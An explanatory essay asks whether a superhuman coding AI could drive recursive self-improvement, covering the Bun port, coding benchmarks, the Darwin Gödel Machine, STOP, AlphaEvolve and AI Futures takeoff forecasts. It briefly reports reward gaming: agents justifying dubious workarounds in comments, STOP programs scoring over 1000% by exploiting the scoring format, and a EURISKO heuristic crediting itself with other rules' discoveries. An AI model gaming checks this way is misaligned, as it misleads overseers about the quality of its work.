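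He first spent about three hours discussing with the model, Claude, how patterns in Zig should map onto Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, about 64 copies of Claude at a time worked through all 1,448 files. For each file, one copy wrote the Rust code and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the change, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

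At first none of the new code worked. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and then turned to Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks. Because the tests are in TypeScript, they could run on the new version unchanged. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and Sumner adopted the new version once all the tests passed. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, which makes the agents about 33 times faster in calendar time. The port introduced 19 known regressions (faults in things that used to work), and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

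The agents ported Bun at superhuman speed, but they worked from an existing design, because Sumner chose to keep the architecture and make the Rust look like a mechanical copy of the Zig. He also stepped in when agents began writing long comments to justify dubious workarounds, and told the reviewers to reject them. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely wrote that the method depends on a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and on an extremely robust test suite. He quoted the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who finds the model best at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions". A port with a million automatic checks is close to an ideal verifiable task, so it is better evidence for Yudkowsky's fast "coder drone" than for a superhuman designer.

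### Tests that leave the design to the agent

In many coding benchmarks, as in the Bun port, somebody else has supplied the structure. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, in which agents add features to existing projects. One task is to extend how a small programming language selects parts of a list. Even tests of building whole programs often supply the design. According to *Repo0* (2026), the benchmark Commit0 provides the file layout and function interfaces, and NL2Repo-Bench includes the correct architecture in its instructions. The practical reason is that a test can call a function inside a program only if the function has the expected name, so agents in *The Code of Theseus* (2026) receive a list of the modules, classes and functions that the tests use.

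*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by testing only how programs behave. Agents get a working program and its manual, but not the source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. They can run the original as often as they like, and they choose the language, the data structures and how to divide the program into parts. The 200 tasks range from small utilities to the video software FFmpeg, and the original programs have a median of 8,635 lines of code. The 186 tasks in *E2E-SWE* (2026) start from a written specification and an empty folder.

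| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | An existing project and a feature to add | 70% of tasks solved |
| *E2E-SWE* | A full specification and an empty folder | 67.7% of tasks solved at the first attempt |
| *ProgramBench* | A working program to imitate and its manual | No task fully solved; at least 95% of tests passed on 3% of tasks |

These results don't show a simple gap between coding and design. Agents do almost as well from an empty folder in E2E-SWE as inside existing projects in DeepSWE, although the tasks and models differ. The ProgramBench scores date from May 2026, and developers have since replaced the models tested, so the scores shouldn't be treated as a limit on current systems. The scoring is also strict, because one wrong detail fails a task. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule for projects built from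 a requirements document. Of the 121 failures that went through the full set of hidden tests, 95 had passed at least 90% of the tests.

One ProgramBench experiment is relevant to design judgement. It required the models to use a different programming language from the original program's. The two strongest Claude models did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%. If a model does better when a choice is taken away, it was probably choosing badly. The experiment covers only the choice of language, but a designer makes that choice at the start, and every later decision depends on it.

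### Measuring the design itself

A program can pass all its tests and still be badly designed. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, argues that hidden tests can't detect whether a programmer chose good abstractions or whether new code fits the existing architecture. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) measures some of this separately. Its 36 problems are split into 196 checkpoints, and at each one the agent has to extend its own earlier code. The benchmark tracks how concentrated the program's complexity is and what share of the code is redundant. Both measures got worse as the agents worked, and faster than in a sample of existing Python projects. Better prompts improved the initial code but didn't stop the decline. No agent solved a whole problem, and the best one solved 14.8% of the checkpoints.

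In ProgramBench, too, the models' code looked very different from human code, with longer functions and often everything in a single file. This isn't necessarily bad design for an AI. People divide programs into modules partly because they can hold only a little code in mind, and a system that can take in the whole program might need fewer divisions. This defence is plausible for ProgramBench, where nobody has to extend the finished program, but less convincing for SlopCodeBench, where the agents had to keep building on their own work.

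Choosing what to test is also a kind of design. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents write tests for 165 applications from their specifications, then ran those tests on versions of the applications that each violated a single requirement. The strongest agent's tests caught just over half of the faulty versions, even though agents could build applications that passed most of the reference tests. Giving the agents a correct version to run made no difference. An AI that modifies itself needs to know whether each change has broken something, so this weakness would matter more for self-improvement than for ordinary programming.

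Current systems are strongest at carrying out a design and weaker at producing or checking one. So far this counts against the narrow proposal, because a narrow super-coder has to be superhuman at design. Hall would expect this pattern, but it doesn't prove him right. These models already know a great deal about the world, so a lack of general knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason their designs are poor. The reason may be that developers train coding models heavily on verifiable tasks, and good design is much harder to score automatically than working code. If so, a better way of scoring designs could make a model a much better designer without improving its other abilities.

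### Savants and strange intelligence

Hall's objection treats general intelligence as one thing that a machine either has or lacks. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject this view. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of both. There are countless possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so an AI might rank above the human level under one weighting and below it under another that is equally reasonable. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it works like ours, and expect AI to remain "strange", with a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unlike our own.

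Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI with an uneven ability profile, and she puts chatbots such as ChatGPT in this category. Unlike a chess program, they can handle many subjects and combine material from them, but they fail at some things that ordinary adults find easy. To match a normal human profile, they would have to lose some abilities as well as gain others. Schneider warns that people who expect a humanlike AI to arrive before superintelligence may be caught off guard.

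On this view, a superhuman software designer doesn't first need to be generally intelligent in the human sense. But even if intelligence isn't a single scale, we still don't know which abilities an AI can have without others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to weak correlations between intellectual skills across animal species, whereas a language model learns its skills together, from much of the same text. A system could plausibly design neural networks better than anyone while being hopeless at reading facial expressions, but it could hardly do so if it were hopeless at understanding a specification or judging whether an experiment had worked.

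## Programs that rewrite themselves: what they change and where they stop

A modern AI keeps most of its abilities in its weights, so unlike Yudkowsky's hypothetical seed AI, it can't rewrite everything about itself by editing source code. Since 2023, researchers have built several programs that rewrite the parts of themselves that they can edit. Their results are some of the best evidence on whether coding skill is enough to build a better AI and whether the gains compound.

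### What a coder can change

| What the coder changes | Example | How to test a change |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | A better tool for editing files | Run the system on a set of tasks, which takes minutes or hours |
| Low-level computing routines | A faster way to multiply matrices on a particular chip | Check that the answers are still right and time the routine, often within minutes |
| Training code | A different rule for adjusting the weights | Train a network and measure it, which takes minutes for a tiny one and weeks or months for the largest |
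| Network architecture | A different arrangement of the network's layers | Train a new network, usually from scratch |
| Training data | A new set of practice problems | Train on the data, then test the abilities it was meant to improve |

Changes to the scaffold and the low-level routines take little compute to test, but they do not make the model itself more capable. Developers usually test changes to the training code, the architecture or the data on small networks first, and then have to check whether they still help at full size.

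A program can also alter weights directly. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a system called GENOME that varies and selects small sets of extra weights attached to a trained model. The system doesn't need to understand what any weight does. Most of the best-known self-rewriting programs change the scaffold instead, where little is lost if an idea fails.

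### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, code, environment and goal. One part of the program works on the task while another searches for a proof that switching to new code now would serve the goal better than carrying on. The machine rewrites itself only when it finds such a proof. Carrying on would include looking for an even better replacement, so the proof also establishes that waiting isn't worthwhile.

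If the axioms are true, the machine can't make a harmful edit, including the kind that broke EURISKO's control loop. But it also can't make any improvement it can't prove, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

The practical difficulty is worse, because nobody knows how to write axioms from which a program could prove whether a change to itself will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding tools to a coding agent, where the effect depends on the model's training. A testing tool that suits one agent may confuse another. Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible version was out of reach until capable language-model agents arrived, and the newer systems test their changes instead of proving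 that they help.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine begins with one coding agent, made of a language model and a deliberately simple scaffold. The scaffold has a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing files or overwriting them whole. The agent can edit the scaffold, which is ordinary Python code, but the model's weights stay fixed. Each round has five steps.

1. The system picks a parent from an archive, which at first holds only the starting agent.
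2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code, producing a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent. The system discards the rest.

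The choice of parent favours agents that score well and that the search has neglected. If an agent solves a fraction *α* of its tasks and already has *n* working children, its weight in the draw is

*w* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. An agent that solves 40% of tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.27, slightly more than the 0.25 of an agent that solves 50% and has one child. No imperfect agent's weight ever reaches zero, so the search can return to what looked like a dead end. In the main experiment, the best agent's line of descent included two agents that had scored worse than their parents.

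Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems reported in open-source Python projects. The best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in six programming languages, a run that used OpenAI's o3-mini to attempt the tasks raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves a tool that could view chosen lines and replace particular strings. They also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one. These are sensible improvements that a human engineer might have made.

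Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores below come from a sample of 50 tasks, so they differ from those on the full benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
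| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in which the starting agent makes every edit is the most useful for judging whether the improver itself improved. With that fixed editor, the score on SWE-bench rose 19 points. Letting the improved agents do the editing added another 11 points, so they were probably better at improving agents than the starting agent was. The share of children that could still edit code, a more direct measure of skill at self-modification, was also higher in the full system, at 51.3% compared with 32.5% with the fixed editor. But the share was also 32.5% in the version without an archive, where agents did edit themselves, so some of the benefit came from having better parents to choose from.

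The eleven-point difference may also overstate the effect. The full run cost more than twice as much as the run with a fixed editor, and better agents tended to use more computing power per task, so some of the gain came from that extra computing power. Zhang and colleagues measured the variation in scores between runs only on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

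They then put other models into the finished scaffolds. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the scaffold developed on SWE-bench raised the score from 19.0% to 59.5%, a bigger gain than with the original model. But the scaffold developed on Polyglot with o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. That scaffold seems to have made up for weaknesses in o3-mini that Claude didn't have. So a better scaffold can add to the gains from a better model, but a better model can also make the scaffold redundant.

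The gains tapered off quickly when the starting agent did all the editing. The full system was still improving when its run ended, and Zhang and colleagues left open whether it would keep improving in a longer one. They did identify a limit, because the scaffold can only draw on abilities the fixed model already has. They hoped a later version would rewrite its own training script, but considered this too expensive to try. The agents also couldn't change the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

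*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which estimates an agent's value from its whole clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. This comes closer to measuring what recursive self-improvement needs, since a mediocre programmer may still produce excellent successors. Gödel Agent (2024), which predates the Darwin Gödel Machine, edits its own program while running. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Gödel Agent and the newer Hyperagents can also rewrite the procedure that governs their modifications, which the Darwin Gödel Machine can't do.

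### The Self-Taught Optimizer and weaker models

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, had already tried a simpler loop and compared models of different strengths. They began with a short program called an improver. Given a piece of code and a way of scoring it, the improver asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since the improver is also a piece of code, it can work on itself:

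*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

Here *I*ₜ is the improver after *t* rounds, *L* is the language model and *û* is the scoring rule. An improver's score is the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of practice tasks. Each round, the current improver searches for a version of itself with a higher score.

The main task was a puzzle in which a program receives strings of ten bits, each labelled according to whether certain hidden positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Some of the labels are wrong, and the program has to label new strings. With GPT-4, the average score on new examples rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 proposed search methods such as genetic algorithms, which combine and vary promising solutions. One rewritten improver also beat the original on five other tasks without further adjustment. On 3SAT, a logic problem, it scored 75.1%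 against the original's 21.2%, but on an assignment problem it scored only 22.1% against 20.6%.

With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average score fell as the rounds went on. Only three of GPT-3.5's 25 runs improved the score by at least 3%. Its ideas were often reasonable, but its code was too simple or wrong. Sometimes it proposed randomly replacing bits of text, which did little harm to a short solution but damaged the longer improver. Mixtral's scores fell more slowly because many of its changes were harmless, such as better documentation.

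GPT-3.5 started with a higher score than GPT-4, 65% against 61%, because GPT-4 tended to write ambitious solutions that ran out of time. The loop then raised GPT-4's score and lowered GPT-3.5's. This supports the proposal's emphasis on coding skill, since GPT-4 is the stronger coder, but it gives no reason to think that the improvement would continue for long.

The GPT-4 improver did improve, as measured by the practice tasks. Zelikman and colleagues warn that this measures skill at self-improvement only indirectly, since a program that is better at improving other programs isn't necessarily better at improving itself. The language model never changed, and any round could make the next one worse. The loop also needs a scoring rule that takes little compute and is hard to cheat. An early version of their scoring rule gave some programs an accuracy of over 1000% because they returned their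 answers in an unexpected format. The score rose without the program getting any better, as it did for the EURISKO heuristic that got itself credited with other rules' discoveries.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's own infrastructure

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, applies a similar search to software that people already use, including the software that trains Google's models. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains, a programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores new versions. Language models propose changes, the evaluator runs the changed programs, and a database keeps a varied set of those that score well. The models receive some of these programs when they propose the next changes.

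Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones. This sped up an important kernel, a small routine that runs on the chips, by 23% and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main AI model, by 1%. The overall saving was small because the kernel took up little of the training time. A routine that runs 23% faster finishes in about 19% less time, so if that saved 1% of the total, the routine must have accounted for about 5% of it. Even if AlphaEvolve had made the kernel take no time at all, a 100-day training run would still have taken about 95 days.

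AlphaEvolve also made one version of a routine called FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster, and cut the time to optimise such routines from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. Google Cloud reports that a better method of scheduling jobs recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. This is worth a lot of money to Google but adds little to the computing power available for AI.

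The white paper *AlphaEvolve* also describes improved mathematical algorithms, including one that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous method needed 49. The team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It beat the best known result in 20% of them and only matched it in 75%, perhaps because some of those results can't be improved. For many of these problems, it evolved programs that search for answers. Early programs were good at making large gains from a crude start, while later ones were good at making small improvements to nearly optimal answers.

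The gains from optimising a single component run out in the same way, and someone then has to choose another. By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company was regularly using the system to help design its next AI chips. AlphaEvolve had also taken two days to find better rules for managing temporary storage, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That is far more than the 1% gain on Gemini, possibly because Google's engineers had already removed most of the waste from their own code. All these figures come from Google and its customers, and they don't measure how much faster Google now develops AI.

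AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so faster Gemini training feeds back into it, but only once people train a new Gemini. A 1% saving in training time doesn't by itself make the new model better at writing code. If Google uses the saved time for more training, the model might be slightly more capable. Yudkowsky's loop would continue only if that gain helped AlphaEvolve find another saving at least as large. Google's published results don't show whether it does.

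Google researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to design neural networks, though only very small ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), it worked on probes, which are small classifiers that read a larger model's internal activity. Starting from a simple script, it generated and tested about 2,500 designs in one run. This still required human work. The researchers typically began with a small run, checked the designs on data outside the search, and worked out why the results there lagged behind the scores AlphaEvolve was optimising. They then started a larger run and fixed the new bottlenecks it exposed. Similarly, a researcher told Der Spiegel that with current systems, people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve.

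### Automated experiment loops in 2026

In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised a loop called autoresearch. A coding agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs a short experiment, keeps the edit if the model's score improves, and tries again. This is closer to the work of building an AI than editing a scaffold is. But the loop as it stands improves the small model, not the agent that edits the code. Short experiments also favour changes that help early in training, and those changes may not help a large model trained for months.

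Other researchers responded by adding a second loop. In *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026), an inner loop works on a task while an outer loop reads the inner loop's code and records, looks for bottlenecks, and writes new search methods into the code as it runs. The paper reports that these methods helped the inner loop find better solutions, which would make it a better improver.

The start-up Weco built a similar system called AIDE². Its earlier agent, AIDE, does machine-learning work by searching through possible programs, testing each and branching from the promising ones. AI Engineer describes AIDE² as an outer loop that rewrites this agent and selects improvements under fixed evaluation budgets. Noqta (2026) reports that the outer loop ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the agent on Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model that allowed many more trials for the same money. Weco reports that 100 steps over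 eight days produced seven successively better versions of the agent.

Seven records in 100 steps is weaker evidence of compounding than it sounds. Suppose that no step built on any other, and that every new version were an independent draw from the same distribution of quality as the original agent. The *k*-th new version would then have a 1 / (*k* + 1) chance of beating everything before it, which adds up to about 4.2 records on average over 100 steps. Most random changes to a well-made program do harm, so AIDE² probably did better than this comparison suggests. Still, the size of the gains and whether they hold on new tasks matter much more than the number of records. The agent also improved only as a researcher, on Weco's measure, because the outer loop that rewrote it stayed the same.

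Recursive, a company founded to build self-improving AI, reports that its automated research system beat a record that people had set on a public leaderboard over two years. The claim appears in a press release from Amazon, which is selling the company computing power under a $410 million agreement. In the release, an Amazon executive says that "every research loop generates the next experiment". If so, an AI company has a reason to keep buying computing power even when each experiment yields little.

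### A threshold for self-improvement

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think most of these loops level off because the systems are below a critical threshold. The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines at least as complex, and the process could become explosive. STOP looks like a small example of this, since it declined with weaker models and improved with GPT-4, although the improvement was nowhere near explosive.

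Zhang, Yuan and Zhang treat introspection as the threshold for self-improving AI. They define it as a system's ability to simulate its own operations and use the result to decide what to change. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene implies that a program can obtain a complete description of itself and compute with it. They use this theorem to construct an introspective program that could, in principle, modify every part of itself. They also prove that no general method can decide whether a given modification is an improvement. They think current language models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning that the models can report some things about themselves but don't have complete access to their own workings.

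The proof shows that introspective programs are possible, but it doesn't show that a lack of introspection limits today's systems. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang call introspection a candidate necessary condition for complete, autonomous self-improvement, and they give no way to measure how far a system is from the threshold. A narrow super-coder might not need to cross it. Human researchers have built better and better models without being able to read the weights, by learning how training works and testing the results, and an AI could build its successor the same way.

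A super-coder could not easily avoid the problems that make existing self-improvement loops level off. Without outside feedback, language models often fail to correct their own reasoning, and revising an answer can make it worse. In Self-Refine, a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own output, but the output stops improving after a few rounds. Training new models on the output of old ones can also cause model collapse, in which the models gradually lose the variety of the original data. Model collapse is less serious where a program can throw out bad examples. STaR, an earlier system, filtered out attempts that led to wrong answers, and models trained on their own remaining reasoning learned to solve harder problems.

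Code that must pass tests suits that kind of filtering, which helps explain why self-rewriting programs have done best at programming. But the Darwin Gödel Machine and the other systems depend on tests that people designed, and those tests can't detect further improvement once a system has learned everything they measure. A newer system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, lets the evaluators change along with the agents, but only at controlled intervals so that the standard doesn't change constantly. A person or another system then has to check that the new evaluators are better judges, because a flawed evaluator could reward results as meaningless as STOP's 1000% accuracy.

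## What AI research needs besides code

People chose the problems that the self-rewriting programs worked on and wrote the tests. A laboratory that wants to build a better AI has to find its own problems and decide what would count as solving them. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), who work at Meta, argue that coding isn't solved yet and that there is "much more to 'solving' AI than coding alone". They list the main activities of AI research, including identifying problems, building benchmarks, inventing methods, designing and running experiments, and analysing errors. Most of these involve some coding, but only a few are mainly coding.

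They also point out that the big advances in AI usually paired a new method with new data. AlexNet, the network that transformed image recognition, needed ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Chatbots needed examples of people's instructions with good responses, and a method for training on human ratings. A superhuman programmer could have written AlexNet years earlier, but would still have needed the photographs to train it.

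### One project from idea to result

Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would get better at mathematics if it were trained on problems in order of difficulty. She first has to decide whether the idea is worth a month of work by reading what others have tried and guessing how large the benefit could be. Then she designs an experiment, choosing how big a model to train, what to compare it with, and how large a difference would convince her. She also needs thousands of problems with correct answers and a way to rank them by difficulty.

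Next she writes and debugs the training code and the scripts that measure the results. The job waits in a queue for chips and then runs. Then she has to work out whether the ordering helped or whether the model just saw more problems that resembled the test.

The figures below are invented, and real projects vary a great deal.

| Stage | What it mostly depends on | Days now | Days with coding ten times faster |
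|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Research taste | 2 | 2 |
| Designing the experiment | Research taste | 1 | 1 |
| Gathering and checking data | Some code, some judgement | 2 | 2 |
| Writing and debugging code | Coding | 10 | 1 |
| Waiting for chips and for the run | Computing power | 4 | 4 |
| Interpreting the result | Research taste | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 20 | 11 |

Coding is half of this project, so making it ten times faster makes the whole project only about 1.8 times faster. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the general point in 1967, about computers with many processors. If coding takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by

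speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of time spent coding | Coding 10 times faster | Coding 100 times faster | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The last column shows the limit that Brooks described for software tools. If coding is half the work, making it ten times faster gives most of the possible benefit, and no increase in coding speed can more than double the overall pace. A superhuman coder would then be hardly more useful than a merely fast one, unless it also reduced the other half of the work.

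### What changes when code is cheap

Faster coding might well shorten the other half of the project too. Amdahl's law applies to a fixed list of work, and researchers change the list when one item on it starts to take much less time. Suppose that better monitoring would let the researcher stop a failing run early and save two of the four days of waiting, but that the monitoring code would take five days to write. Today, writing it would add three days to the project. With coding ten times faster, the extra code takes half a day and the whole project takes 9.5 days, which is 2.1 times faster than the original and above the supposed limit of 2. For the same reason, she might replace one large run with several small ones, or rewrite a slow routine so that it needs less chip time.

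Researchers can also change how they spend their time, and Forethought expects them to spend more of it on the tasks that still delay research once AI does the rest. In the example, the researcher is busy for 16 of the 20 days, and faster coding cuts this to 7. If she starts another project whenever she would otherwise be waiting, she can finish about 2.3 times as many projects, but the laboratory will need 2.3 times as many chips. Without more chips, faster coding makes the queue longer, and the four days of waiting become six or eight.

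Progress then depends on how much a laboratory can learn from each hour of chip time. Economists frame this as a question of how well labour can substitute for computing power. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula in which output approaches a ceiling if only labour grows.

### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to quantify these dependencies. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, placed a superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence within months of one another in 2027. Its superhuman coder, which is close to a narrow super-coder, was an AI as productive as a company would be if it had 30 times as many coders, all as good as its best one and working 30 times faster.

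In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier forecasts with a single model and revised the milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Can do all of an AI project's coding in place of its entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Also has the research taste of the top human researcher, so it can do all the research |
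| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Exceeds the project's top researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

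An AC is a weaker milestone than the old superhuman coder because it only has to match the output of the human coders while using no more than 5% of the project's computing power. The first three milestones concern AI research and the last two concern general ability. The project describes its conversion from one to the other as very rough.

In the model, software progress depends on research effort, which is research taste multiplied by the rate at which the project can run experiments. That rate depends on coding labour and chips. Extra coding labour has diminishing returns, so having 100 times as many coders has the same effect as making the original coders work ten times faster. Chips would still limit the project even if coding labour were unlimited. The forecasters were very unsure how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research, and their 90% range ran from 2 to 201 times.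 By Amdahl's law, these speedups correspond to coding taking up 50% and 99.5% of research time.

Between AC and SAR, the AI's research taste catches up with that of the best human researcher. AIs first replace the researchers with the poorest taste, which raises the project's average only a little. The average rises faster once the AI has better taste than most of the staff, because everyone then relies on its choices. Beyond SAR, the forecasters expect better coding to matter less and less. If an intelligence explosion happens in their model, improvements in taste mostly drive it.

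They ask whether taste alone could sustain such an explosion, with no further gains in coding or computing power. Suppose that each doubling of software efficiency makes further progress 2^*β* times as hard and the AI's taste 2^*m* times as good. Each doubling of research speed then takes *b* times as long as the one before, where

*b* = 2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

The median values in December 2025 were 0.315 for *β* and 0.248 for *m*. At those values, taste doubles after about four doublings of software efficiency, but by then progress has become 2.4 times as hard, so each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the last. The doublings speed up only if *m* is greater than *β*, which happened in 38% of the simulations. The project calls this speed-up a taste-only singularity. In the older *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, and 17% of the new simulations were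 at least that fast.

The estimated time between coder and superintelligence grew accordingly. With forecaster Eli Lifland's parameters, the median simulation took five years to get from AC to ASI, while 26% of simulations took under a year and 43% took under three years. Lifland's own probabilities for those two outcomes were 30% and 60%. He thought that AI would also speed up chip design and production, which the model leaves out, and that a project with a huge amount of AI labour could shift to research that needs fewer chips per idea.

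Little evidence supports some of the model's inputs. The forecasters assumed that the best researchers get 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, and that taste keeps growing by a similar factor with each step in ability. A survey of twelve people gives some support for this pattern within the human range. Before the model's allowance for limits on taste, an AI three times as far above the median as the best researchers would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste, but nobody knows whether experiments that much better exist.

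### The 2026 updates

The forecasts moved again in 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In August, the project moved the dates only slightly earlier but changed how it estimated them.

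The earlier method relied on time horizons, which measure the longest coding tasks an AI can complete by how long those tasks take humans. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compiles these figures. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a critic of the method noted that a single parameter, which describes how the difficulty of doubling the horizon changes, could move the predicted date of the AC from 2028 to 2049. The August update added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and one on AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates.

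Kokotajlo's version of the coding method uses only three numbers. He estimates that AI currently makes coding at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus 1) doubles every five months, and that an AC would make coding 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date around May 2028. These speedups are for coding alone. If coding takes half the time in a research project, making it 20 times as fast would make the whole project only 1.9 times as fast.

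The August update also added the time needed to train a new model before a software improvement can take effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. But a forthcoming test of research taste led Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale, which made them more likely. Kokotajlo's estimate was already 3. According to the AI Futures Project, this parameter is the main reason the two disagree about how fast AI will improve once it can do all the coding.

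### Whether a coder could acquire taste

Lifland and Kokotajlo treat research taste as a separate part of the model, but they assume that fast progress in coding tends to go with fast progress in taste. Kokotajlo thinks it reasonable to guess that taste will be improving significantly by the time AI agents speed up coding by a factor of ten or a hundred. METR's simpler model doesn't separate the two skills. They could lie on a single range of decisions, from small ones like choosing the next line of code to large ones like choosing the next year's research.

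The best argument for this view is that taste comes from experience. A researcher who has seen hundreds of experiments succeed and fail can guess how the next one will go. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025) proposes that language models could gain this intuition more efficiently than people do, by reading many papers and finding patterns that people miss. An AI that writes code with little effort could also run and learn from its own small experiments.

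However, published papers cover what the field already knows, and intuitions drawn from them become less reliable as research moves on to questions the papers don't cover. Small experiments may also teach an AI little about large ones. Even small experiments take chip time, so writing code easily doesn't give an AI unlimited experience.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes the test by P-Zero Research that influenced Lifland. The test separates taste from coding by splitting the work between two AI agents. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, but never writes or sees the code. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, does all the coding. The eight tasks come from the everyday work of AI laboratories, such as selecting training data, and each attempt is limited to 40 hours on a single chip.

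For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions with the same coding agent, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They measured taste by how much chip time a researcher needs to reach a given score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, the model's taste is twice the expert's. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 on this scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. In the twenty-day project, taste at that level would cut four days of chip time to less than two.

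The best score has doubled about every three months since December 2025. On that trend, the best models at the end of 2025 had only about a quarter of the experts' taste in choosing experiments, although they had the same excellent coder. So excellent coding does not make up for choosing the wrong experiments. But the result also suggests that AI can acquire taste, at least for problems of this kind.

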